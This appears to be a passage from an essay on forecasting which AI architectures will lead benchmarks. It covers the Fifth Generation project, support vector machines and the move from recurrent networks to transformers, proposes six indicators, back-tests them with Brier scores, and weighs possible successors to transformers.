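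A benchmark can also become obsolete before a forecasting question based on it resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. The ImageNet contest ended in 2017. Forecasters writing a five-year question should therefore name a replacement benchmark or specify who will choose one.

The list of rivals needs an entry for "none of these". A third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked methods that were still unknown. This was sensible, because new designs can take the lead within a few years. At the end of 2016, a forecaster listing the designs that might lead language benchmarks in 2021 could not have included the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The probabilities for all the entries must add up to 100%, so a forecaster can raise one only by lowering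 another.

### How other contests turned out

A reference class is the set of similar past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. The closest match to the brain-inspired programmes is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. Japan's trade ministry wanted to build parallel computers that would reason by logic, understand speech and draw on large stores of knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

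One of the project's main targets was a machine that made 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. A workstation at the time made about 100,000. Like SyNAPSE's neuron counts, the target measured only the machine's capacity. In October 1989 a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project was "pretty much on track". Other specialists told the newspaper that the project had moved away from AI towards parallel processing and logic programming.

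Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing computers that reasoned as people do. Tech Monitor reported that most participating companies had built only one-off prototypes and put none into production. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that few people needed a special machine. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later.

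Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, defended the project in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992). He argued that there had been no alternative to logic in 1982, when neural networks were "a good seven years away". He also observed that the government's plan for its next programme was almost identical, with neural networks in place of logic. Japan had therefore picked the winning approach 20 years before AlexNet, but the breakthrough happened in Toronto.

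Support vector machines, the best-known of the kernel machines that Vladimir Vapnik preferred, had more success. They sort examples into two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In the 1990s they beat neural networks on many problems with a few thousand training examples. According to PyImageSearch (2014), researchers once thought they had more or less solved classification. Deep networks overtook them once researchers had a million labelled photographs and enough computing power to train on that many.

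A leading AI design can be replaced within a few years. Between 2014 and 2016, recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, became the dominant approach to machine translation. Intel's *The Oral History of AI* describes how Google, Facebook and Microsoft soon had translation systems based on them. By the end of 2016 recurrent networks had benchmark wins, cheap hardware and many users, yet transformers replaced them on most language benchmarks within about two years. A forecaster relying on that evidence would have been right to favor deep networks on parallel chips, but wrong about which kind of deep network would lead.

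### Six indicators

The reference class gives a starting figure, which six kinds of evidence can raise or lower.

Benchmark results are most informative when outsiders with no stake in the outcome set the test. The forecaster should compare an approach's best score with its best rival's on such a test and consider the size of the lead. Hidden answers and recent questions make cheating and leaks less likely.

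A second measure is how fast the results improve for a given amount of money. Suppose one approach has an error rate of 20% that halves every ten years, and a rival with the same budget has an error rate of 30% that halves every four years. They are level after $t$ years, where

$$30 \times 2^{-t/4} = 20 \times 2^{-t/10}$$

which gives $t \approx 3.9$. The approach that looks worse today would be ahead in a five-year forecast. This only works if there are several years of comparable results, which brain simulations never had.

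The approach also needs a training method that keeps working as systems grow. To check this, researchers can train the same design at three or more sizes, each about ten times larger than the last, and see whether its results on new examples improve with size. A large network can train quickly and still give disappointing results, as the Stanford group's network with 11.2 billion weights did.

A forecaster can look up the price of the hardware an approach needs, how many units are sold each year, and who pays to develop the next version. Deep learning used GPUs, and video game players paid for most of their development.

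Adoption by people with no stake in an approach is harder to fake than praise. Forecasters can measure it by counting papers and products from groups that neither invented the approach nor received money to try it. The Fifth Generation project was in trouble by this measure well before it closed, since even its own partners did not put the machines into production.

Finally, the forecaster can count how many of a programme's milestones measure ability instead of size. Recognising nine out of ten objects in photographs that the builders have never seen would count, unlike TrueNorth's million neurons.

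These indicators overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't count, for example, a benchmark win and the investment that follows it as fully separate evidence.

### A back-test at three dates

We can test the procedure by imagining a forecaster who makes predictions at the end of 2009, 2012 and 2014, using only what was public at the time. ImageNet's contest began in 2010, too late for the first forecast, so we use PASCAL Visual Object Classes, an academic contest that started in 2005, in which programs had to find objects such as cars and dogs in photographs. Each time, the forecaster predicts whether a deep network trained on GPUs will have the best published result on PASCAL's object-finding test in five years.

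All the probabilities below are illustrative. By 2009 the forecaster could look back on four challengers in AI: special-purpose LISP computers, the Fifth Generation project, neural networks in about 1990 and support vector machines in about 1995. Only support vector machines had become a leading method within about five years. One in four is probably too high a starting probability, because people remember famous challengers and forget the rest, and several methods were competing for first place on PASCAL. A cautious forecaster might start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

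At the end of 2009, methods that relied on hand-designed image features led PASCAL. But Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, had already reached the best results on handwritten digits, and had found that enlarging the training set helped most. Raina and colleagues had just trained networks up to 73 times faster on a gaming card. Suppose the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.5 for the cheap hardware and by 1.5 for the training method:

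$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = \frac{1}{4}$$

Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%.

By the end of 2012, AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition. Microsoft's head of research had also demonstrated speech translation from English into Mandarin using deep networks, so a large company with no need to favour deep networks had adopted them. But methods using hand-designed features still led on the PASCAL benchmark, which had only about 11,500 training photographs, a hundredth as many as ImageNet, and nobody knew whether deep networks could work with so few. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 6 for the ImageNet result and by 1.5 for Microsoft's adoption gives 9 to 4, or about 70%.

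Two years later that doubt had gone, because researchers at Berkeley had trained a network on ImageNet, adjusted it on PASCAL's photographs and beaten the previous best result by a wide margin. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) reported that deep networks had won "numerous contests". Multiplying the odds by another 4 gives 9 to 1, or 90%.

GPU-trained networks led the PASCAL test at the end of 2014, 2017 and 2019, so the answer was yes each time. The table compares the procedure with three other ways of forecasting. In one, the forecaster trusts programme announcements, such as Markram's ten-year promise in 2009 and IBM's launch of TrueNorth in 2014, and so gives GPUs a much lower probability.

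| Forecaster | End of 2009 | End of 2012 | End of 2014 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the six indicators | 20% | 70% | 90% | 0.25 |
| Trusts programme announcements | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Expects the current leader to stay ahead | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The indicators do much better than the announcements, but no better than answering 50% every time. Almost all of the error comes from 2009, when the procedure missed deep learning's rise. On the two later dates, its average score is 0.05. The procedure therefore recognises a winner soon after the first big public result, but not much earlier.

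It is more useful for rejecting weak challengers. Suppose the question had been whether a spiking network on neuromorphic hardware would lead the PASCAL contest. A forecaster who saw no results on outside benchmarks and no general training method might have said 2% at each date, for a score of 0.0004. Someone who trusted the announcements and said 40% would have scored 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to the programmes' supporters because no programme had promised to win this contest, although DARPA had promised machines that could see.

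### Why the back-test proves little

Anyone who sets these probabilities today already knows the outcome. Raising the 2009 figure from 20% to 40% would improve the procedure's average score from 0.25 to 0.15, and lowering it to 10% would worsen the score to 0.30. Both 40% and 10% would have been easy to defend in 2009. The three dates also belong to a single contest, so they are closer to one test of the procedure than to three.

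The choice of indicators has the same weakness. Mass-market hardware is on the list because GPUs won, and someone who had studied only the Fifth Generation project might have chosen other indicators. The end of recurrent networks is a fairer test because the indicators were not drawn from that contest, and the procedure would have failed it. A forecaster can guard against choosing indicators in hindsight by writing down the indicators and their weights now, applying them to contests that are still open, and publishing the scores whatever they are.

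### Neural networks would have failed in 2000

The strongest objection to relying on benchmarks is that neural networks did badly on them for years. *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, a listener's blog post about a talk by Yann LeCun, makes this point in defence of spiking chips. LeCun stopped working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002, and he told Intel's interviewer that other researchers had ignored and even mocked them.

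He also told Intel that convolutional networks always had the best results on MNIST's handwritten digits, with support vector machines close behind. This is nearly right, although a support vector machine took the record in 2002 with an error of 0.56%, before Simard and colleagues won it back the next year with about 0.4%. A careful forecaster in 2000 would have noticed this strength, but digits were a narrow test, the networks ran on slow CPUs, and researchers were leaving the field. The procedure might have given neural networks a 5% chance of leading most image and speech benchmarks by 2005.

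That forecast would have been correct, as would a similar one for 2010. Rejecting neural networks in 2000 was a mistake only for someone looking 15 years ahead or deciding whether to fund the research at all. A 5% chance of a very valuable result can justify a small programme such as CIFAR's, so the procedure is a poor guide to what to fund. A forecaster who uses it should repeat it every year.

The same caution applies to spiking networks, since we can infer little about 2041 from a low probability that they will dominate in the next five years. But unlike neural networks in 2000, they don't have a leading result on a widely used test set by others.

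### What might replace today's language models

Transformers have led most language benchmarks since about the end of 2018. Suppose the question is whether they will still do so at the end of 2031. One simple starting point assumes that today is a random moment in the transformer's time at the top. The share of that time already gone is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. Transformers have led for 8 years, so they will last at least 5 more if that share is no more than 8 out of 13:

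$$\frac{8}{8+5} \approx 62\%$$

At the end of 2016, when recurrent networks had led for two years, the rule would have given them a 29% chance of leading for another five, which was suitably cautious. But at the end of 2014 it would have given deep networks only a 17% chance of staying ahead that long on PASCAL, which was far too low. Like any other base rate, the rule's estimate needs to be adjusted for other evidence.

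Most of the evidence favours transformers. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) argues that they are the standard design because they improve smoothly with more data and computing power, not because they are elegant or brain-like. By mid-2023, researchers had proposed many more efficient versions of attention, but none had replaced the standard one outside a few niches.

The main argument against transformers is the amount of computation they need. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long takes 100 times as many comparisons. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, mathematicians have proved that no amount of engineering can remove this limit. The article also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI betting that someone will find a new design that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on recurrent networks. But a proof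 that attention needs this much computation doesn't show that a design needing less can do the same work.

| Approach | What would raise its chances | What would lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, including hybrids with attention in at least half their layers | Smooth gains from the next tenfold increase in training | Several laboratories dropping attention from their best models |
| Designs with little or no attention, which keep a running summary of the text | A win on outside benchmarks at equal training cost, repeated at larger sizes | An advantage that shrinks as models grow |
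| World models, which learn to predict what will happen in a scene | Better results than language models on robot tasks that outsiders choose | Language models trained on video doing the same tasks as well |
| Spiking networks and other brain-like designs | A lead on any widely used test, with training from scratch | More announcements that give only neuron counts |
| None of these | A surprising result from an unfamiliar method that other groups can repeat | Several more years without one |

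LeCun now backs world models. According to Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the field's history, he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he helped start to develop them. World models have done well on some tests of video understanding but have not matched language models at general work. LeCun asked the makers of spiking chips what benchmark they had beaten, and both his question and the blogger's reply now apply to his own approach.

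The next big change may come from how models are trained rather than how they are designed. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to focus on improving training with reinforcement learning instead. A transformer trained in a completely new way would not count as a change in the Frankle–Rush bet, even though the new method might matter more than a new kind of layer.

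AI itself may also speed up the search. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of sudden gains in ability. If AI systems can test thousands of designs that people would never have time to try, an unknown method could appear and take over faster than the transformer did. This gives forecasters a reason to assign "none of these" a higher probability than past contests alone would suggest, perhaps 15% or 20% over five years.
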